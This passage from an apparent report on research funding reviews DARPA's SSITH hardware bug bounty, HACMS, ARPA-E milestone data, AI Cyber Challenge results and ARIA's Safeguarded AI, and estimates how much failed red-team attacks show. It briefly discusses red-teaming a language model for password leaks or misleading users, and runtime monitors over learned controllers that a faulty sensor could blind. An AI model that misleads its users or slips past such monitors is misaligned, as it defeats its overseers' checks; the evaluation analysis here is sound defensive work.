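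- CHERI, from Cambridge and SRI International, attaches to every memory reference the range of addresses it may reach. It would stop a program that tried to read outside its list, as Bentley's could.
- Morpheus, from the University of Michigan, encrypts memory references and changes the encryption 20 times a second, so whatever an attacker learns is out of date within 50 milliseconds.
- Sanctum, from MIT, runs sensitive code in enclaves, which are compartments that even the operating system cannot read.
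- HARD, from Lockheed Martin, adds circuits that watch the main processor for signs of an attack.

The security company Synack ran the bounty with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service. Synack used its own vetted researchers and recruited others through an open contest, in which more than 500 people registered and 24 qualified. Participants worked remotely on copies of the processors in Amazon's cloud. Each copy ran a full set of software, including applications such as a medical database with invented patients. The applications contained flaws that an attacker could have exploited on an ordinary processor. Participants could attack these applications, or write a flawed program of their own and show that the processor failed to protect it.

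DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours looking for flaws and found ten valid ones, seven critical and three of high severity. Most of the reports involved programs the participants had written themselves. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system. The design teams repaired four flaws during the event and the participants checked the repairs, although another DARPA page gives the number repaired as three.

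The rate of one flaw per 1,300 hours (ten flaws in 13,000 hours) may have depended largely on one participant. People spent about 22 hours each on average, and nearly all of them found nothing. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA's hardware bug bounty*, the most successful participant describes four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI. If DARPA counted them the same way, he found six of the ten, and at most four others found any. Without him, DARPA might have announced only four flaws after almost the same number of hours, even though the processors would have been no safer.

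He was also new to Synack, having joined through the open contest that summer, which is the best argument for a bounty over a single hired team. Ability is so uneven and hard to spot in advance that it helps to let many people try. In one of his attacks on Sanctum, he asked for an enclave with about a quintillion mailboxes, and the calculation of how much memory they needed overflowed, an error Bentley would have recognized.

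### The chip that nobody broke

Nobody found a flaw in Morpheus. The University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021) says the chip proved "unhackable". But Todd Austin, who led the design, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers*, "I think it is hackable," and adds that hacking it would be very hard.

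The same article reports that 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours trying to break into Morpheus, but those totals cover all the designs. If the hours had been split evenly among the four teams' processors, Morpheus would have received about 3,250. The split was probably uneven, because participants could choose their targets. Austin wanted to make the chip so hard to understand that attackers would be discouraged. If he succeeded, participants hoping for a cash reward had good reason to choose other targets. The top finder describes no attempt on Morpheus. He targeted Sanctum and CHERI, where he could study the source code.

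The test does support the more limited claim that Morpheus helps stop attacks that inject code into the machine from outside. The chip ran software with known flaws, and Austin says that getting in would have been "quite trivial" without its protection, which gives a baseline for judging the bounty's results. He also says that Morpheus does nothing against higher-level attacks, such as slipping database commands into a web form.

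A bounty also produces a poor record of failed attempts, because it pays nothing for reporting them. ARIA's red team, by contrast, has to report everything it tried. DARPA (2021) later released the test platform as open source, so other people can at least repeat the exercise.

### How much to learn from a failed attack

Suppose someone believes, before any testing, that a system has a serious flaw with probability *q*. If the flaw exists, an attack of a certain kind finds it with probability *p*. After *n* such attacks have failed, and if each attack is independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the flaw is there:

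*q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)]

The first term in the denominator is the chance that a flaw exists and every attack missed it. The second is the chance that no flaw exists. If *q* is 50%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that one attack finds the flaw | After 1 failure | After 3 failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
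| 50% | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

A failed attack by a strong team is better evidence that a system has no flaw than several failed attacks by a weak team. To bring the probability of a flaw below 1%, a funder would need seven failed attacks by a team that finds half of all flaws, but 44 by a team that finds a tenth of them. The number needed also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the attacks. If a complicated new system starts with a 90% chance of having a flaw, five failed attacks by the stronger team still leave a 22% chance.

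The formula also overstates the evidence from a team that attacks the same way every time. Suppose half of the possible flaws are of a kind the team finds 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind it never finds. Its average success rate is 45%, and five independent failures at that rate would lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 5%. But these failures are not independent, so the probability falls only to 33%. The first failure lowers it to 35%, and the other four only confirm that there was no flaw of the kind the team can find. TaxiNet's errors raised the same problem because they were not independent either.

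A funder with money for five attacks should therefore hire different kinds of attacker instead of rehiring the same one. It should also be wary of excluding areas from the attackers' scope. The HACMS red team could not count flaws against the program if they were in areas DARPA had excluded, so *p* was effectively zero for those flaws, and the team's failure to find flaws elsewhere was no evidence that the excluded areas were secure.

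### Where *p* comes from

*p* has to be measured, because it can't be determined from a red team's reputation. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests one way to do this, which is to plant flaws and count how many the attackers find. The seven finalists together found 54 of 63, or 86%. If they searched another program that had a 50% chance of containing one such flaw and found nothing, the probability that it contained the flaw would fall to 12.5%. This estimate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones. For learned components, a funder could take networks deliberately trained to have faults, such as braking the cart too late, and mix them in with the networks it wants to test.

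Another method is to pay two teams to search the same system separately. Suppose one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so its eight flaws seem to be about 40% of the total, which would be about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. DARPA's announcement about SSITH does not list how many people found each flaw, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the processors.

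Attackers can also estimate *p* only for the property they are attacking. A week of failed attempts to make a language model leak a password is little evidence of whether the model would mislead its user, and it may be impossible to plant a convincing example of misleading behavior.

### Milestones on paper

Attacks show whether a system holds up, but a program manager also has to decide whether a project deserves another year of funding. Milestones work best for this when they include a number that both the manager and the team can measure, like the SafeDocs limits on how many harmless documents a parser could reject. Neema's targets for Assured Autonomy bidders were only illustrative, so it would have been harder to fail a team for missing them.

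DARPA's managers have differed on how strictly to test projects. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes an agency that relied mostly on choosing good people in the 1960s and 1990s. George Heilmeier, in the 1970s, and Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, put more weight on go/no-go reviews. Under Tether, a missed milestone could end a project, and the share of DARPA's funding that went to university researchers fell by half.

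It is hard to establish how often DARPA stops projects. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever gained access to its internal archives. The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that copied much of DARPA's model and let researchers study its records. Hiar (2026) reports in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* that ARPA-E has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009.

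### How often a missed milestone ends a project

ARPA-E's managers rate every project each quarter as green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations*, a chapter of a 2017 review, reports that 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but that the agency ended only 25 of 440 early, or 6%. The chapter describes all 440 as "completed" but elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the rate 11%. In early 2014, the acting director told Physics Today that the agency had terminated 18 of 362 projects, or 5% (*ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*).

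Even on the smaller count, about 91 projects had a red quarter, and the agency ended at most 25 of them. So at least seven in ten of the projects that missed a go/no-go milestone continued. After a red quarter, a project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter.

Managers changed projects much more often than they stopped them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, which undercounts the changes because the database did not record revisions to a milestone's target or date. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, on an average award of $2.3 million. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that managers adjusted timelines most often and reacted more strongly to poor results than to good ones. Projects that managers had cut back produced less in the short term than others that ended up the same size. This may be because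 managers had identified the weaker projects or because the cuts disrupted the work.

This flexibility makes sense in research, because a team whose battery misses an unrealistic target may still have learned enough to justify another year of work. The Academies add that a fixed rule, such as ending any project after two quarters rated red, would punish a team whose leader had fallen ill. But the manager who forgives a missed milestone often designed the program and chose the team, and so has strong reasons to see the work as promising.

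In safety research, there is also a danger that people will mistake a lowered milestone for evidence of safety. If the milestone requires a monitor to stop the aircraft in 99.9% of trials and it does so in 99%, the manager can reasonably lower the target and let the research continue, but nobody should then cite the revised milestone as evidence that the aircraft is safe. A funder could avoid this confusion by listing research targets, which the manager may change, separately from the conditions for any public safety claim, which only an outside evaluator may change.

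ARPA-E's records are also mildly encouraging about changes of leadership, such as the one at Safeguarded AI. About 70% of projects had at least one change of program director, and the Academies found no sign that this made them more likely to end early or finish badly. But most of those projects kept their goals, whereas Ammann changed much of what Safeguarded AI was trying to do.

### When the DARPA model suits a field

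Azoulay and colleagues argue that the model works best under three conditions. The field needs a clear mission with measurable goals and intermediate goals. The technology should exist but be young, so that extra effort still brings large improvements. And something should be preventing private companies from developing it on their own.

Verified software easily meets the first condition, because a red team can attack a kernel and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof. Azoulay and colleagues consider a US program to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain a poor fit, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. "Make advanced AI safe" also fails the condition, but some parts of AI safety do have measurable goals, such as verifying a larger network or bounding the failure rate of a particular controller, and a program manager could organize a program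 around those. A program to establish whether a model has good values would have no obvious test of whether it had succeeded.

The other two conditions change quickly. Proving properties of trained networks is certainly a young field. Writing proofs about ordinary code was a young field in 2012, but AI companies now do it without public money, and ARIA stopped its £18m award partly because it expected them to. Companies have less reason to pay for an independent red team or a public specification of acceptable risk, because their competitors would benefit equally. A red team and a specification therefore look like better uses of public money.

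The model also depends heavily on its managers. They often leave before anyone knows whether their program worked, so a failure may have little effect on them. At ARPA-E, about half of the projects that managers selected would have been rejected if the agency had simply followed its reviewers' scores. The Academies found no evidence that these projects did worse, but too few had finished for a proper statistical test.

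Much of this research comes from one small group. *Funding Breakthrough Research* has four authors, all of whom took part in the Academies' 2017 review, two as committee members and two, Goldstein and Kearney, as consultants. Their access to the data makes the work valuable, but the three sources are not three independent confirmations.

A newer review, summarized by Lowry (2026) in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, compares companies that won awards with applicants that did not. The winners later received more patents and more outside funding, though part of the difference may come from the agency picking companies that would have done well anyway. The review also recommends that ARPA-E explain more openly what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. DARPA and ARIA could do the same, because an account of a failed attempt to specify harm or verify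 a network would save the next team a lot of time.

### What the programs cost

Official figures are patchy, and they measure different things. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Program | Total budget | Other published amount | Period | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | – | $18m for the Air Team, from a participant's website | 2012–2017 | Two vehicle teams and a red team |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | – | – | Qualifier in 2015, final in 2016 | Over 100 entrants, 7 finalists |
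| AI Cyber Challenge | – | $29.5m in prizes | 2023–2025 | 42 entrants, 7 finalists |
| Assured Autonomy | – | – | 2018–2022 (planned) | – |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | £20m for the 2026 security call | 2024–2027 | 9 application teams, 8 security projects and others |

These amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Most are recent enough that it makes little difference, but US consumer prices rose by roughly a third between the middle of HACMS and 2025, so the Air Team's $18m would be about $24m in 2025 money. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £18.5m, almost exactly what ARIA had reserved for its single machine-learning organization. ARIA's award was therefore large enough to pay for a serious engineering project, at least by the standards of HACMS.

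Dividing these budgets by results would be a mistake because they leave out some costs. The $18m covered most of the work on two aircraft but not the red team. The $29.5m is prize money, which excludes the organizers' costs and the unpaid labor of teams that won nothing. DARPA gave each of the seven finalists $2m before the final, a total of $14m and nearly half the prize money. The $2m may be closer to the cost of building one system. The bug bounty also shifted costs to participants. At $100 an hour, 13,000 hours of work would cost $1.3m, but DARPA promised money only for flaws.

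The figures are more useful for deciding how much to spend on evaluation. ARIA's security call set aside 10–15% of its funding for the red team. That seems a sensible minimum, and the share should probably rise as AI makes proofs cheaper.

The main caution for a safety funder is that the HACMS Air Team started with a verified kernel and a verified compiler, which had taken many person-years of work that others had already paid for. A program to prove how a large trained network behaves would have no such foundation, so the same $24m would probably achieve much less.

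## How programs chose demonstrations and customers

A research program needs a demonstration that persuades outsiders and a transition customer who will pay to use and maintain the result. Ammann writes that a proof has value only if other people are prepared to rely on it. The needs for a demonstration and a customer can conflict, because a demonstration must involve a hard problem to persuade people, while a customer usually wants to start with an easy one.

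### After the helicopter

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers carried out transition studies with several military programs. According to Fisher and colleagues, these covered small ground robots, kits that let transport vehicles drive themselves, control screens for machinery on ships, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS tools could help. In some studies, researchers also applied the tools to part of the system, often working with the system's own engineers.

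Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would require proofs in their contracts. Companies would then learn to produce proofs to win those contracts, and later use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps.

DARPA reports that it later applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher credits HACMS with a clause in a 2018 defense law that told the Pentagon to study such methods but did not require their use. Eight years later, the Pentagon official Forrest Shull still listed the lack of clear guidance rewarding adoption as an obstacle (Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*).

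Shull counts over 20 successful transitions to defense acquisition programs. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, call the successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services", although all three work with DARPA and support its methods. Both descriptions could be right, because Shull does not name the transitions, and each could be anything from a trial of one tool to a system in daily use.

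Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, told aircraft maintenance companies that the methods were ready for real use but that DARPA had not worked out how to spread them. She compared them to immunization: "You need herd immunity" (Aviation Week). The comparison is only partly right. A verified kernel protects an aircraft whether or not anyone else has one, but the HACMS aircraft obeyed every authorized command, so an attacker who took over an unverified ground station could still fly them.

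### Drone software that already had a buyer

DARPA's PROVERS program aims to let ordinary engineers use formal methods. One of its teams, led by Collins Aerospace, is working on RapidEdge, the company's software for drones that carry out missions together. The Army had already chosen RapidEdge for a family of drones launched from helicopters, according to Shephard Media's *US Army picks RapidEdge as mission system for Air Launched Effects*. Collins Aerospace (2024) planned to demonstrate the PROVERS tools on those drones, so the results could be used in a product that the Army wants.

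*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes the first result. RapidEdge ran unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and guided several simulated drones through a surveillance mission. The drones flew as they had in an earlier flight demonstration. The team used a development board connected to a simulator because it expected the flight hardware to change soon. RapidEdge also needs several processor cores, which seL4 did not yet fully support, so two of its applications ran in the simulator instead.

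Boeing's engineers had taken the same step with the helicopter by early 2014, but the step adds little security by itself. Cofer points out that the RapidEdge virtual machine exposes only one interface, which leaves fewer ways in, but the planned firewalls and behavior monitor had not yet been added. The kernel was reused from the helicopter along with its proof, but engineers still have to divide up the software of each new system.

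AI may reduce that work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to turn written requirements for a textbook example, an incubator for newborn babies, into formal contracts for the software. The agent worked for over 33 minutes without completing one task. After the team gave it rules drawn from verified examples, it produced more than 40 contracts, and the resulting code passed verification. The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also used a newer model in that demonstration.

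### Measuring what adoption costs

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months on equipment already in use, with DARPA and the armed services sharing the cost. The projects measure how resilient the software becomes and how much money, time and expertise this takes, so that the services can see what they would have to spend. The findings will go into a guide for other military programs.

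The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for the first project because it had lower technical and cultural barriers, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). That is a sensible way to get a first success, but adoption will probably be harder on most other weapons. The Army was considering a whole acquisition line instead of one vehicle, which would be more difficult and more informative.

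The projects are also short. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, so a Capstone has time for only one or two upgrades. It can measure the initial effort but not the effort of keeping proofs up to date for years. Re-verifying seL4 after one small change once took about a person-year. This effort matters more now that over 80 defense programs follow a policy that, according to Shull, requires working software at least once a year.

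DARPA also planned smaller, 18-month Accelerator projects, in which a red team attacks a system before and after engineers apply the tools. The first attack provides a baseline, which ARIA's security call does not require. Comparing the two attacks still would not isolate the effect of the proofs, because engineers could also fix the flaws in the red team's first report without formal methods.

According to Shull's schedule, the Capstones will run until 2028. He calls it a misconception that formal methods cost too much. He says a 2025 assessment of one product found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but he gives no figures. He may be right about the lighter methods, but the seL4 figures make it quite reasonable to believe that full proofs cost too much, and the Pentagon is still collecting the data that could refute that belief.

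Shull's most practical proposal is a ladder of five things a contract could require:

1. an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture
2. a description of the valid inputs at every interface
3. a certificate of memory safety
4. models and proofs of stated properties
5. a full specification of correct behavior, with proofs of security against a stated threat model

An official can require a memory-safety certificate in a contract and check that it arrives, but nobody can check that software is impossible to hack.

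### Paying for deployment

After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4m, available only to teams that show they have deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects (The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025)). These projects can include hospital systems, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

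Paying for deployment is a good idea, but the sum is small, about a twentieth of the $29.5m in prizes, or $200,000 for each of the seven finalists if they shared it equally. The finalists had designed their systems for cloud computing, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, but Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers need something cheap that runs on one machine. Open-source maintainers also need standard interfaces and a clear process for getting from an AI's bug report to a finished patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a track with limited resources and plan deployment with maintainers from the start.

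OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026) reports that some teams have since found bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. AI-written patches can pass automatic checks and still be wrong, so a sponsor could base payment on how many patches the maintainers have kept after six months rather than on whether someone has installed the tool.

### Why adoption stayed slow

In the helicopter demonstration, expert attackers could not escape from a partition, but a program office would still not know what the same protection would cost on its own system or who would maintain it. DARPA acknowledges that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones, take longer to learn and need more upfront investment.

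The program of the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference for the kernel's users and developers, describes a deadlock. Companies will not invest in better tools without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require formal verification, and authorities will not require it until the tools mature. Fisher and colleagues had hoped that military contracts would instead lead investment, demand and requirements to reinforce each other.

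Fisher and colleagues also point to liability. Society has not traditionally held software companies responsible for flaws in their code, so a company may lose little by not paying for a proof. But a company that runs its own software suffers from its own bugs. Facebook built a tool called Infer that checked each code change in under ten minutes, and programmers had to deal with any problems it found before submitting the change. Infer rules out only a few kinds of error, so it is much easier to adopt than full verification. Still, liability looks like the best explanation, because it also accounts for the faster progress at internet companies, which faced the same shortage of experts.

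Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company Kry10 builds products on seL4, puts more of the blame on researchers. In the summit program, he calls the remaining obstacles largely self-inflicted, citing over-promising and tools that are painful to use. Tompkins's estimate that formal methods could eliminate up to 80–90% of the Pentagon's cyber vulnerabilities may be an example of over-promising. Fisher and colleagues discuss only errors in the code itself and note that security also depends on factors such as passwords, configuration and whether users can be trusted.

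Regulators could help by accepting proofs as evidence. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security rules for digital products. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reports that the drafters of the Act's operating-system standard, which is not yet final, have accepted her proposals to include formal verification. Under the earlier draft, the maker of a verified system would still have had to provide weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors.

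### Four domains for safety research

Funders of AI safety research also have to choose where to demonstrate their methods. In its 2024 call for applications, ARIA looked for problems where the science is settled, lack of trust is limiting the use of AI, and there is an existing controller to compare against. The table compares four domains on similar criteria.

| Question | Security software | Aircraft taxiing | Power grids | Drug supply chains |
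|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed specification? | Often, for protocols and memory safety | For the aircraft's position, but not for camera images | For frequency, but not for an acceptable risk of blackouts | No; manufacturers and hospitals may disagree |
| Can people check the assumptions? | Mostly, by testing hardware and tools | Partly; light and weather vary too much to cover fully | The physics, yes; demand and worn equipment are harder | With difficulty; they concern many companies and people |
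| Is failure visible quickly? | In a red-team test, yes; real break-ins may go unnoticed | Within seconds | Within seconds for frequency; rare blackouts take years to count | Perhaps only after weeks or months |
| Is there a buyer? | Yes, but adoption is slow | Aircraft makers, if regulators approve | Grid operators and equipment makers | Possibly drug companies |
| Is a learned component involved? | Usually not | Yes, to interpret images | Optional | Optional, for example to forecast demand |

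Security software does well on the first four questions largely because it usually has no learned component. Taxiing most clearly needs a learned component, but a committee that includes Cofer is still writing guidance on certifying machine learning for aircraft.

In power grids, the first buyers may want software isolation more than a learned controller. ABB, which makes protection and control equipment for energy systems, has evaluated seL4 as a way to run safety-critical and ordinary software on the same hardware. This would let ABB update the ordinary software with less recertification. Proving properties of a learned controller is more ambitious. Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and hopes AI can instead find certificates like the score in the blackout example.

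HASH's team is already working with industrial partners on drug supply chains, according to Ammann's programme page. But manufacturers and hospitals would first have to agree on how much risk of a shortage is acceptable.

### The case for and against security first

Security offers fast feedback because a red team can attack a new component within weeks. The need is urgent because AI is making attacks easier, and skilled people are willing to do the attacking. Later projects with learned components could also use verified software to protect their runtime monitors.

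ARIA left verified software out of its 2024 applications call. It considered such software highly suitable for a simple version of the gatekeeper, but thought the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. It also noted that the world model in such work is implicit in the specification. A team can therefore succeed without showing that it can accurately model a grid or a hospital, or prove anything about a trained network.

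Starting with security is reasonable, especially as a test of how much AI has reduced the effort proofs require. The objection becomes stronger if ARIA funds nothing else before the programme ends. AI companies are already proving properties of ordinary software, while the planned test of certified controllers was dropped along with the second phase of applications.

### What a second demonstration would need

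A second demonstration should let a learned component make real decisions and test its world model against measurements. A grid battery would be a manageable example. Suppose the battery stores 10 megawatt-hours, and a neural network decides when to buy and sell electricity. The owner has promised to supply the grid with 5 megawatts for half an hour in an emergency, so the battery must always hold at least 2.5 megawatt-hours.

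A runtime monitor could protect this reserve by blocking any sale that would use it. But the monitor would work just as well if the network made random decisions, so the team should also prove that the network never requests such a sale at any price and charge level within stated ranges. Existing verifiers could probably prove this because the network has so few inputs.

The monitor would then help test the world model. If the battery behaves as the model predicts, the monitor never intervenes, so every intervention is a sign that an assumption may be wrong. The monitor could still miss a faulty charge gauge, because it relies on that gauge itself. If the gauge shows 2.5 megawatt-hours when the battery holds only 2.25, the reserve lasts 27 minutes instead of 30, and the monitor doesn't detect the shortfall. An independent team should therefore occasionally discharge the battery and measure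 the energy it delivers. The same team should attack the controller and choose some of the test conditions.

The network should also have to earn more than the conventional controller it would replace, or the owner will have no reason to use it. Before the work starts, the owner and the grid operator should agree on the specification, and the owner should commit to using the network if it passes and to paying for new proofs when the software changes.
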